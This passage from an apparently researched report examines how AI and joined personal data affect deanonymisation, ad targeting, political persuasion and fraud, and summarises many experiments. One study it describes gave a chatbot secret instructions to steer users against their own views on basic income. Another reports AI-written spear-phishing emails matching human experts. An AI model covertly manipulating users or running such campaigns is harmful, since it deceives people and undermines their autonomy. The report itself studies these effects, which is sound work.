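OpenAI gives users several controls, but users have to work through them one by one. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Disconnecting an app ends ChatGPT's future access to it but does not delete conversations that already used the app's content. The summary of what ChatGPT remembers may omit details.

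### Advertising on remembered conversations

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system selects an ad based on the current conversation and, if the user has personalization on, past chats and memory. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation.

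OpenAI gives advertisers totals such as views and clicks, but not users' chats or memories. It does not accept political ads, keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics, and did not at first offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Advertisers therefore benefit from a user's profile without seeing it, and the silo around that profile consists largely of OpenAI's own rules, which the company can change. The first users who could connect their bank accounts had Pro accounts, which carry no ads.

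The advertising system also links the assistant to the identifiers that the rest of the industry uses. Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media bought ads on ChatGPT and reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026) that advertisers can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs to reach particular users. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI replied that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and that advertisers cannot see who matched. The minimum prevents an advertiser from targeting Joyce alone, but not from including her in a large list of people with something in common.

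Buchodi, an independent researcher, found in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (2026) that code advertisers install on their own sites sends OpenAI data about the page, along with an identifier linked to the visitor's ChatGPT account. OpenAI can therefore connect the page data to the account, but the measurements don't show what it does with that connection.

### Which silos this defeats

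Language models weaken economic silos the most, because a searcher no longer needs a strong reason to try to name someone when an attempt costs a few dollars. At the prices that Lermen and colleagues paid, trying 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a campaign, a company or a police department could afford.

Removing names, as a technical silo, fails for people who write a great deal or have a public career, but often works for people who have left little on the web to match. An organization that releases interviews or chat logs cannot easily tell in advance which people are in which group, so it should not treat removing names as sufficient protection for any of them.

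Legal silos still protect records that have never become public or gone on sale. A model can't find Joyce's tax return on the web. It can estimate a bus driver's income fairly well, but it can't learn that she deducted a gift to a civil liberties group unless she has mentioned it somewhere. Her insurer's claims file is protected in the same way. If she uploads these documents to an assistant for help with her taxes or a medical bill, the silos don't protect the copy, because the duties of the tax agency and the insurer don't apply to it.

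Rules against disclosure keep the tax agency's file from reaching outsiders, but they do not stop the agency's officials from adding outside information to it, including purchased data. An official who wanted to find Joyce's anonymous posts would start with her name, address and employer, which is more than Lermen and colleagues gave their agent.

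## How much personal data improve persuasion

A language model can write a separate message for each voter about as cheaply as it can profile her. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly tested whether messages tailored to personal data, such as a voter's age, party and worries, persuade better than the same text sent to everyone. Most of the gains they found are small, and several of the larger ones come from comparing tailored messages with weak alternatives.

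### The gain from tailoring

Suppose a sender has several messages and knows how far each would move each person's opinion. The gain from tailoring is the average shift when everyone gets the message that works best on them, minus the average shift when everyone gets the one message that works best overall:

gain = average over people of (each person's largest shift from any message) − (largest average shift from any single message)

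An illustrative example has two messages and two groups of equal size. The figures are shifts in support for a policy, in percentage points on a 0–100 scale.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Message 2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

A sender without personal data does best by sending everyone message 1, which moves people by 4.5 pp on average. A sender who can tell the groups apart sends message 1 to group A and message 2 to group B, which raises the average by 0.2 pp, to 4.7 pp.

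Tailoring helps here only because the most persuasive message differs between the groups. If message 2 moved group B by 3.6 pp instead of 4.4, the groups would still respond by different amounts, but message 1 would be the best choice for both, and knowing who belonged to which group would not improve persuasion. Changing the group sizes doesn't increase the gain much. With the figures in the table, it peaks at about 0.27 pp, when group B makes up two-thirds of the population.

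Misclassifying people quickly shrinks a gain this small. If the sender classifies only 80% of each group correctly, about the best accuracy language models achieved when guessing Reddit users' party, the gain falls from 0.2 to 0.08 percentage points. Below two-thirds accuracy, ignoring the data and sending everyone message 1 works better than targeting.

A data silo reduces a persuader's gain from personal data by the difference between the gain with joined data and the gain with one holder's data. If group B consists of people with a particular illness, a campaign that cannot get the insurer's file loses the whole 0.2 pp gain. If the groups are the two parties, the county's voter file already separates them, so joining it to tax and health records would add nothing unless those records split a party's voters into groups that prefer different messages.

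Many experiments compare tailored messages with random or mismatched ones rather than with the best single message. In the example, people move by 4.4 pp if they get one of the two messages at random and by 4.1 pp if they get the message meant for the other group. Tailoring therefore appears to add 0.3 pp compared with a random message and 0.6 pp compared with a mismatched one, but it adds only 0.2 pp compared with the best single message.

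### One trait against several

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared microtargeted ads with the best single message. According to the MIT News article *Study*, the researchers first tested video ads on more than 23,000 people in two campaigns, one about the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and one about universal basic income. A machine learning model learned from the results which ad would work best on which people. More than 5,000 participants then saw either basic information, the best ad overall, a random ad, or the ad the model chose for them based on one to four personal traits.

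Choosing each person's ad by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Using several traits together, such as ideology, age and moral values, added no further benefit. The advantage differed considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment on a less common kind of campaign. The absolute gain may also be small. If the best single ad moved opinion by 2 percentage points, a 70% advantage would add 1.4 points.

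Silos would have protected these participants very little, because one trait was enough and American campaigns can usually get a voter's party or a good guess at it. Extra traits can matter more in other settings. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimates how tailored messages would affect the energy efficiency of the light bulbs people choose. With the ten most influential traits, tailoring lowered the average energy intensity from 1.87 under the best uniform message to 1.86. With twenty traits, the average fell from 1.88 to 1.84. The gain was about four times as large with twice as many traits, so a silo that hid half of them would have removed most of it.

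In these experiments the sender picked from existing messages, but by 2024 GPT-4 could write a new one for each reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked participants about their demographic and political attributes and passed the answers to the model, which wrote a message on one of four issues while they waited. Averaged over the issues, tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and an untailored GPT-4 message by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages that used one attribute did about as well as messages that used nine.

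The formula for the gain never gives a negative number, because a sender can always use the best single message instead. A model writing for a type of reader can do worse than that message, for example by leaving out an argument that works on nearly everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what people in narrow groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes that put them off. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result doesn't rule out a gain, and expected that later experiments might find one.

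### What the 81.2% figure measures

A much-quoted figure that seems to show a far larger effect comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 900 people for online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

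The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds that the participant ends up agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% therefore combines two changes, replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The estimated rise in the odds is about 49% (1.812/1.219), but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with no gain and with a very large one. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues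 changed the value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* and wrote that the comparison alone cannot establish that personalization helps GPT-4.

The 81.2% figure is an increase in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a result has a 30% chance, raising its odds by 81.2% brings the chance to about 44%. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, misread the figure as an increase "in the probability of persuasion with personalization" when calculating how many participants to recruit. In their own experiment, political texts that GPT-4 personalized persuaded readers no more than neutral texts did. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* quotes the 81.2% without its human baseline.

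Two other results from the debates make it hard to attribute the personalized GPT-4's advantage to personal data. In a text analysis, personalization made no visible difference to the style of GPT-4's arguments. Participants also tended to become more committed to the view they had to defend, except when they debated a personalized GPT-4, so part of its measured advantage comes from preventing that shift. This could matter in politics, but it is different from winning people over.

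*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Only one of these estimates involved personal data, and it came from these debates, so meta-analysis can't yet settle how much personal data improves persuasion.

### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of how much personal data improve persuasion. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in Britain talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 0–100 scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

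The researchers gave models personal data in three ways:

- **In the prompt.** The model's instructions included the participant's starting opinion on the issue and a written explanation of it.
- **In training.** The researchers trained models on persuasive conversations from an earlier stage, about half of which came with data about the participant, so that the models could learn how successful persuaders had used it.
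- **In choosing replies.** A model wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. Another model, which had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising reply, with or without data about the participant.

The last two methods used each participant's starting opinion, written explanation and nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important they considered the issue. All of this data came from participants' survey answers, not from public records or from purchase, browsing or location data.

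Using personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and by no more than 1 point for any method in any experiment. The effect is real, but it is about a twentieth of the average conversation's 9.4-point effect.

| Change | Additional shift (pp) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
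| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking each reply with a model that predicts opinion change (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one 200-word message | 2.94 for GPT-4o, 3.60 for GPT-4.5 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The other changes need no information about the recipient, so data silos would not prevent them. The model's facts and evidence were also sometimes false. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to give information, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

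The test favored tailoring in one respect, the quality of the personal data. A persuader can learn more about what might change someone's view from her own explanation of it than from her tax return or grocery list. The answers were also recent and belonged to the right person, whereas a profile built by record linkage contains wrong matches.

The design may also understate how much personal data help. Every model read what participants typed during the conversation, so even a model without personal data could adapt to them. The 0.43 pp is therefore what a profile adds when people are already explaining themselves. A profile might help more in a campaign that sends a single letter and gets no such replies, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain for single messages from GPT-4.

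A sender who already has personal data will use it even for a persuasion gain of 0.43 percentage points, because adding a few lines to a prompt costs almost nothing. Buying and joining records for that gain is harder to justify when a better instruction to the model costs nothing and, in this experiment, produced a gain five times as large.

### Experiments from 2026

Donations are a harder test of persuasion than survey answers, because donors have to give up money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six social media posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched a person quite different from the reader. People and GPT-4.5 each wrote posts of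 all three kinds.

In the first study, with 658 participants, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, while falsely personalized posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, matched posts received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus, generic posts 11.1% and falsely personalized posts 11.0%. Matched posts therefore gained about a quarter of a cent over generic ones. Because the six posts competed for the same bonus, the result is better evidence of how people divided their gift than of whether personalization would increase total giving.

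The second study reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first but paid new human writers to write for people like themselves. Readers rated the AI's matched and generic posts as equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale, and its falsely personalized posts at 4.55. A correct profile therefore didn't improve the AI's ratings, but a wrong one lowered them, which gives a sender a reason to avoid doubtful links between records.

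Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, used more intimate details. They asked American parents for a child's name, age, gender and location, and an AI wrote two letters as if from that child in 2050, one from a world that had acted on climate change and one from a world that had not. Other parents read similar letters from an unnamed future person, or a factual report. Among the 1,654 parents who read both of their texts, the letters from a parent's own child produced no more support for climate policy or donations to a reforestation charity than the letters from an unnamed person. Neither kind of letter was detectably more effective than the report.

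Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathy with future generations. So a message can feel more personal and move people emotionally without changing what they support or where they send their money.

A model can also tailor what it writes without a file on the user, by asking questions and using the answers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. They had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies, including asking about the user's situation and replying directly to what the user had said. Both strategies were associated with larger changes of opinion.

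The researchers did not assign strategies at random, so the pattern doesn't show that tailoring caused the changes. People who are open to persuasion may say more about themselves, which gives the model more to respond to. The same experiments also weaken the case that information persuades better than tailoring. The instruction to give facts and evidence, copied from Hackenburg and colleagues, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 considerably less so, with no overall gain.

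Some personal data can be collected only while a person is reacting to something. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot secretly or openly received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

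Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position, or roughly 9 points on a 0–100 scale. That is about 20 times the gain Hackenburg and colleagues found, but the confidence interval is very wide (0.06 to 1.07). After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the drop.

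A larger weakness of the design is that switching sensing off removed both the measurements and the instruction to adapt. Nobody in the main experiment talked to a chatbot that had the instruction but received false measurements, so the bodily data may not have caused the effect. The chatbot asked fewer questions with sensing on, and a more assertive manner might persuade people regardless of their pulse.

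### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about whether personal data improves persuasion comes from the choice of comparison. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailored messages moved opinion on support for NATO by 5.62 percentage points, compared with 0.96 for messages written for the wrong attributes and 8.37 for the untailored message. Tailoring looks effective against the mismatched messages but counterproductive against the untailored one. These results come from one experiment, with one model and one issue.

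Several papers that report an advantage for tailored ads don't compare them with the best single ad for everyone, which makes the advantage look larger. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested ads matched to the reader's personality, partly with the help of generative AI. Its simulation suggests that out of every 100,000 people who see matched ads, 2,490 more would count as persuaded than if they had seen ads with a typical degree of mismatch. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, compared AI with human writers of personality-matched ads and found them about equal. This shows that ads can now be tailored cheaply, but not whether tailoring makes them more persuasive.

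The studies also measure different outcomes. The simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, so it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT messages matched to psychological traits affected attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. Intentions are closer to behavior than ratings are, but stating an intention takes as little effort as rating an ad.

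Still, small effects can matter in a close election, and knowing about them may not help people resist them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which personality-matched ads kept their advantage despite pop-up warnings. Where tailoring works, withholding the data may therefore protect people better than a warning.

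The topic also limits how much personal data help. Hackenburg and Margetts found that no kind of message did much to increase support for renewable energy, which nearly everyone in their sample already supported. On sanctions against China, the untailored message was more persuasive than the tailored ones by more than 4 percentage points. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, personalized GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a human on questions where people held weak or moderate opinions, but its advantage was not statistically significant where opinions were strong.

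### Joined records remain untested

The political experiments used between one and about a dozen traits, nearly all taken from participants' own answers. None gave the persuader a set of files like Joyce's five, a browsing history, or phone location records. No published experiment appears to have measured how much joining records from several holders adds to persuasion. Advertising research has come closer. Meguellati and colleagues cite work that predicts personality from Facebook likes, but that work uses one company's data, so it cannot show what a second holder's records would add.

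Joined records might improve persuasion more than traits such as age and party do. Those traits are weak predictors of which argument someone would accept, while a prescription and a fall in grocery spending might reveal a worry that the person would never mention in a survey. A persuader could also use the records to send a message during a bad week. Experiments that ask participants for their traits and then immediately show them a message cannot detect either effect.

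Extra personal data have so far added little to persuasion once a persuader had some relevant information, and learning to use many traits is hard. Ten yes-or-no traits divide a population into 1,024 groups. The 23,000 people in the first phase of Tappin and colleagues' research would supply about 11 per group for each of the two campaigns, and fewer for each of the many ads. Statistical models can combine data from similar groups, but only by assuming that the groups respond alike. A language model avoids this problem by writing from general knowledge, but it may rely on stereotypes.

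Persuaders also need to know which messages work. David Rand, who helped run that research, told MIT News that Facebook can check whether people bought a product after seeing an ad and keep adjusting, while political campaigns struggle to get reliable information on attitudes and votes. A company that can both show people messages and see what they do next can learn which version works on whom. A campaign can learn from the voter file that Joyce voted, but the secret ballot keeps it from learning how she voted.

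## How data help choose whom to target

Choosing whom to target depends on data far more than tailoring the message does. A sender with no data can still use its best general message, but it can't single anyone out.

Combining records from several holders also improves selection faster, because each new source can rule out most of the people wrongly selected using the earlier ones.

### Searching for a few people among many

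Suppose an agency is looking for 10,000 people in a population of 100 million, using a test that flags 90% of the people it wants and 1% of everyone else. The test would flag 9,000 wanted people and 999,900 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged would be people the agency wants.

The agency then gets a second source with the same error rates from another holder, and keeps only the people whom both sources flag. If the two sources err independently, the agency keeps 81% of the people it is looking for, but only one in 10,000 of everyone else.

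| Independent sources that must agree | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 8,100 | 9,999 | 45% |
| 3 | 7,290 | about 100 | 99% |

The arithmetic is the same as in record linkage. Each source is 90 times as likely to flag a person the agency wants as to flag anyone else, so each flag multiplies the odds that the agency wants that person by 90. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to 1 to 111 after a flag from one source, and reach about 0.8 to 1 after flags from two.

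If an officer needs ten hours to check a name, checking the list from one source would take about 5,600 officers a year, and checking the list from two sources would take about 100. A silo between the sources therefore makes the search too expensive for most agencies, though not impossible. AI could lower that cost without breaching the silo. At the price Lermen and colleagues paid per forum user, an agency could have a model research all one million names on the one-source list for $1 million to $4 million.

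### When the sources make the same mistakes

The gain from a second source shrinks quickly if both sources tend to flag the same innocent people. Suppose the agency wants to identify people who attended a series of demonstrations in a town square and uses phone locations and card payments from nearby. If Joyce's bus route ends at the square and she buys coffee while she waits, both sources flag her for the same innocent reason.

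The next table shows what happens if the second source repeats some of the first one's mistakes and the number of correct flags stays at 8,100.

| Share of the first source's wrong flags that the second repeats | Wrong flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 9,999 | 45% |
| 2% | 19,998 | 29% |
| 10% | 99,990 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 499,950 | 1.6% |

Even a weak correlation between the errors causes most of this damage. In the 10% row, the correlation is only 0.09, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The agency can't tell from the list which row applies without investigating a random sample of the names.

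Ten files may therefore provide much less information than ten independent sources. Two location companies may have bought data from the same apps, and two political scores may come from the same voter file. Records from different parts of life, such as tax, health and movement, are less likely to share errors. Separate institutions hold these records, so silos block some of the most useful combinations.

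### What a second holder's data are worth to an advertiser

Advertising researchers have measured how much data from a second organization help a company choose whom to target. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sees what people do in its own apps, but it doesn't see purchases on a shop's website unless the shop installs Meta's tracking code. With that code, Meta's system can show an ad to some users, learn from the reported purchases what kind of person buys, and look for similar people.

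*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers that tested what would happen without these reports. For a small part of each campaign, the system picked the users most likely to click on the ad instead of those most likely to buy. Meta can observe clicks itself. The researchers also withheld the ads from random groups of users so they could count only extra customers, those who would not have bought without the ad.

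The median cost of an extra customer was $38.16 with the outside data. Without the data, the median loss in effectiveness would raise that cost by 31%, to $49.93, so an advertiser with $1,000 would get about 20 extra customers instead of 26. Small advertisers lost more than large ones. Ads that used the outside data brought in more long-term customers per dollar.

Each campaign's ads were the same in both versions, so the difference came from who saw them. Meta also kept all its other information about the viewers. Wernerfelt and colleagues told an American regulator in 2023 that the experiment held the predictors fixed and changed only the outcome that the system learned to predict. The 31% therefore measures the value of one kind of outside data to a company that already has large profiles. A smaller company might gain more or less.

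The experiment measured what each advertiser would lose without the data if prices and competitors' behavior stayed the same. If every advertiser lost the data at once, ad prices might change. The 2022 draft by Wernerfelt and colleagues lists two of the four researchers as Meta employees, and Meta has an interest in showing that tracking is valuable. Random assignment limits how far that interest could affect the result.

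### Choosing voters

Political campaigns score voters in a similar way. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes models that predict how likely each citizen is to take part in politics, support a candidate, and change that support if the campaign contacts them. Nickerson and Rogers argue that the most valuable information comes from what citizens do and what they tell campaigns directly, and that press reports exaggerate the value of consumer data. If they are right, keeping Joyce's voting record from a campaign would protect her more than keeping her grocery purchases from it.

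Even careful selection has produced small effects. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It started with the 31 million registered voters in five battleground states and used scores to pick those in the middle range for both support for Trump and likelihood of voting. It also withheld the ads from a random group.

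*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two groups' turnout and found no average effect. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whose scores leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. The drop alone could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the original estimates.

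Acronym spent about $2.68 per targeted voter. At that rate, a gain of 0.4 points cost about $670 per additional Biden-leaning voter. Imperfect record linkage probably weakened the campaign, since Facebook could match only about 60% of the targeted voters to accounts. The turnout records don't show how anyone voted, so the ads may also have changed some choices that the researchers could not observe.

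In a second 2020 experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the election (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). For one group on Facebook, they removed only ads that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of customers or website visitors. These ads made up 62% of the political ads that ordinary Facebook participants saw.

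Neither kind of removal had a detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. According to Allcott and colleagues, one reason may be how campaigns used their data. Presidential campaigns mostly showed ads to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than decided voters.

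The ads could still have been useful to campaigns despite the null result. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, $1,000 of spending produced at most 8.7 additional voters. At that upper limit, the ads would be competitive with television, for which earlier research found about six votes per $1,000.

Messages that urge people to vote also have small effects. Text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterm elections (Northeastern Global News, 2026), and Kling and Stratmann found that partisan automated calls to selected voters added about three votes per 1,000 people in 2014. Enos and Fowler (2015) caution against concluding from such results that campaigns hardly matter, because modern campaigns both target individuals and contact people on a huge scale.

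Data can still show a campaign whom to leave out. Vote Forward's *2025 Results* estimates that the group's letters raised turnout by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in a Pennsylvania court election, but finds no effect on people who had received letters in an earlier campaign.

Joined data also make it possible to contact the people chosen. *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* describes a test in Ohio that used phone numbers from a data broker to text inactive voters. About 5% of them updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who got no text. The researchers could not have sent the texts without the broker's numbers.

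Whom to target also depends on what the sender wants. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The models changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the petition beforehand, but they increased signing mostly among people who already did. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore target people who already agree with it, while one that wants to change minds should target people who don't. Either campaign needs to know what people already think, which it can often guess from party registration.

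### Getting people into the conversation

AI persuaders do well in experiments partly because researchers pay people to talk to them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. The researchers built a chatbot with common features such as web search and file uploads, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in three states to use it. Although the study paid participants, 4,423 enrolled, or fewer than one in 1,000.

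After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- **Stealth persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
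- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations). The single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations), about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question as a ballot proposal for a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, and the stealth version moved it by 1 point, which could be chance.

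The stealth chatbot usually had no chance to argue, because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of its group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, the share had risen to only 60%, even though the study paid participants for holding at least ten conversations a week.

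Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Even among people who received the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The hard part for a persuader is therefore getting someone to discuss the subject at some length, because a remark in a conversation about something else does little.

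Pushing harder can also put users off. Even with these mild instructions, users in the stealth group were somewhat more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

The experiment doesn't show what personal data would have added. The chatbot always argued against a view that the participant had already given in a survey, and no group had a chatbot without that information. The researchers also didn't use data to pick the people most likely to be open to the argument, or the best time to approach them. Access to Joyce's voting record, purchases and movements might help most with those choices.

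Suppose a campaign invites a million people to talk to its chatbot, 1% accept, and each conversation is as effective as the open one. Those 10,000 conversations would change about 2,100 positions. If joined records could identify a million people five times as likely to accept, the same number of invitations would change about 10,500 positions. Nobody has shown that records can do this, and people eager to discuss politics may be harder to persuade.

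Dobber (2020), in *Data & Democracy*, offers some evidence from a field experiment before the 2018 municipal elections in the Dutch city of Utrecht. People who received a party's microtargeted message became ten percent more likely to vote for that party, relative to a control group. The experiment covered four similar neighborhoods and measured the combined effect of the message and the choice of recipients. Dobber also concludes that finding out which people are susceptible to which information is vital but difficult.

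### Lists of people who are easy to exploit

Fraud works well even when targets are poorly chosen, because messaging the wrong person costs the sender little. A fraudster needs only a few victims who lose a great deal, whereas a political campaign wants millions of votes. Fraud can therefore be profitable even if most people on a list ignore the message.

Lists of such people have been on sale for decades. In *Bilking the Elderly, With a Corporate Assist* (2007), Charles Duhigg of *The New York Times* described the catalog of infoUSA, then one of the largest American list sellers. One list contained 4.7 million older people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Another offered 500,000 gamblers over 55 at 8.5 cents a name, or about $42,500 in total. The description of one list called the people on it "gullible" and said they wanted to believe their luck could change.

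Models can now extend such lists to people who have never lost money to a fraud. In 2021 the US Justice Department announced that Epsilon, a large marketing company, would pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge for selling data on millions of Americans to people who ran fraud schemes against the elderly. Epsilon had used records of past transactions to predict who would respond to a mailing. Meta's system finds likely shoe buyers in much the same way, and neither prediction requires knowing why a person responds.

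Data can also help identify people in distress. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on an internal Facebook document that described to an advertiser how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. The report therefore shows that Facebook could infer these feelings, but not that any advertiser used the inferences. In *Voter preferences, voter manipulation, voter analytics*, Burkell and Regan (2019) call for rules against political ads that use psychological profiles to exploit such weaknesses, partly because a few changed votes can decide a close election.

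Personal data appear to help fraud messages more than political ones. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent Indiana University students harmless imitations of fraudulent emails. When the message seemed to come from a friend, 72% of the students entered their passwords, compared with 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger at the university. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested personalized emails on 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same share as for emails by human experts. Of those who received ordinary mass phishing emails, 12% clicked.

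The second experiment had only about 25 people in each group, and the mass emails may also have been worse written, so the 42-point gap can't be attributed entirely to personal data. People who click are also still several steps away from losing money. Still, there is good reason to expect personal data to have a larger effect in fraud than in politics, because the target of a fraud is judging whether the sender is genuine, while the reader of a political ad is judging an argument. Correct details about Joyce's insurer or prescription would do little to change her politics, but they could convince her that the insurer had written to her.

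Data silos can keep a diagnosis or a bank balance from a fraudster, but they protect less against a list of people who responded to earlier mailings, because one party can hold that list without combining datasets.

### Selection by governments

Governments that look for opponents must find a few people among many, and some scholars think this difficulty limits repression. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) start from the threshold at which a system labels someone a risk. If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people, which overloads the police and creates resentment, but if it is high, the system misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and expect governments to alternate between the two, flagging more people at sensitive moments and fewer after a backlash.

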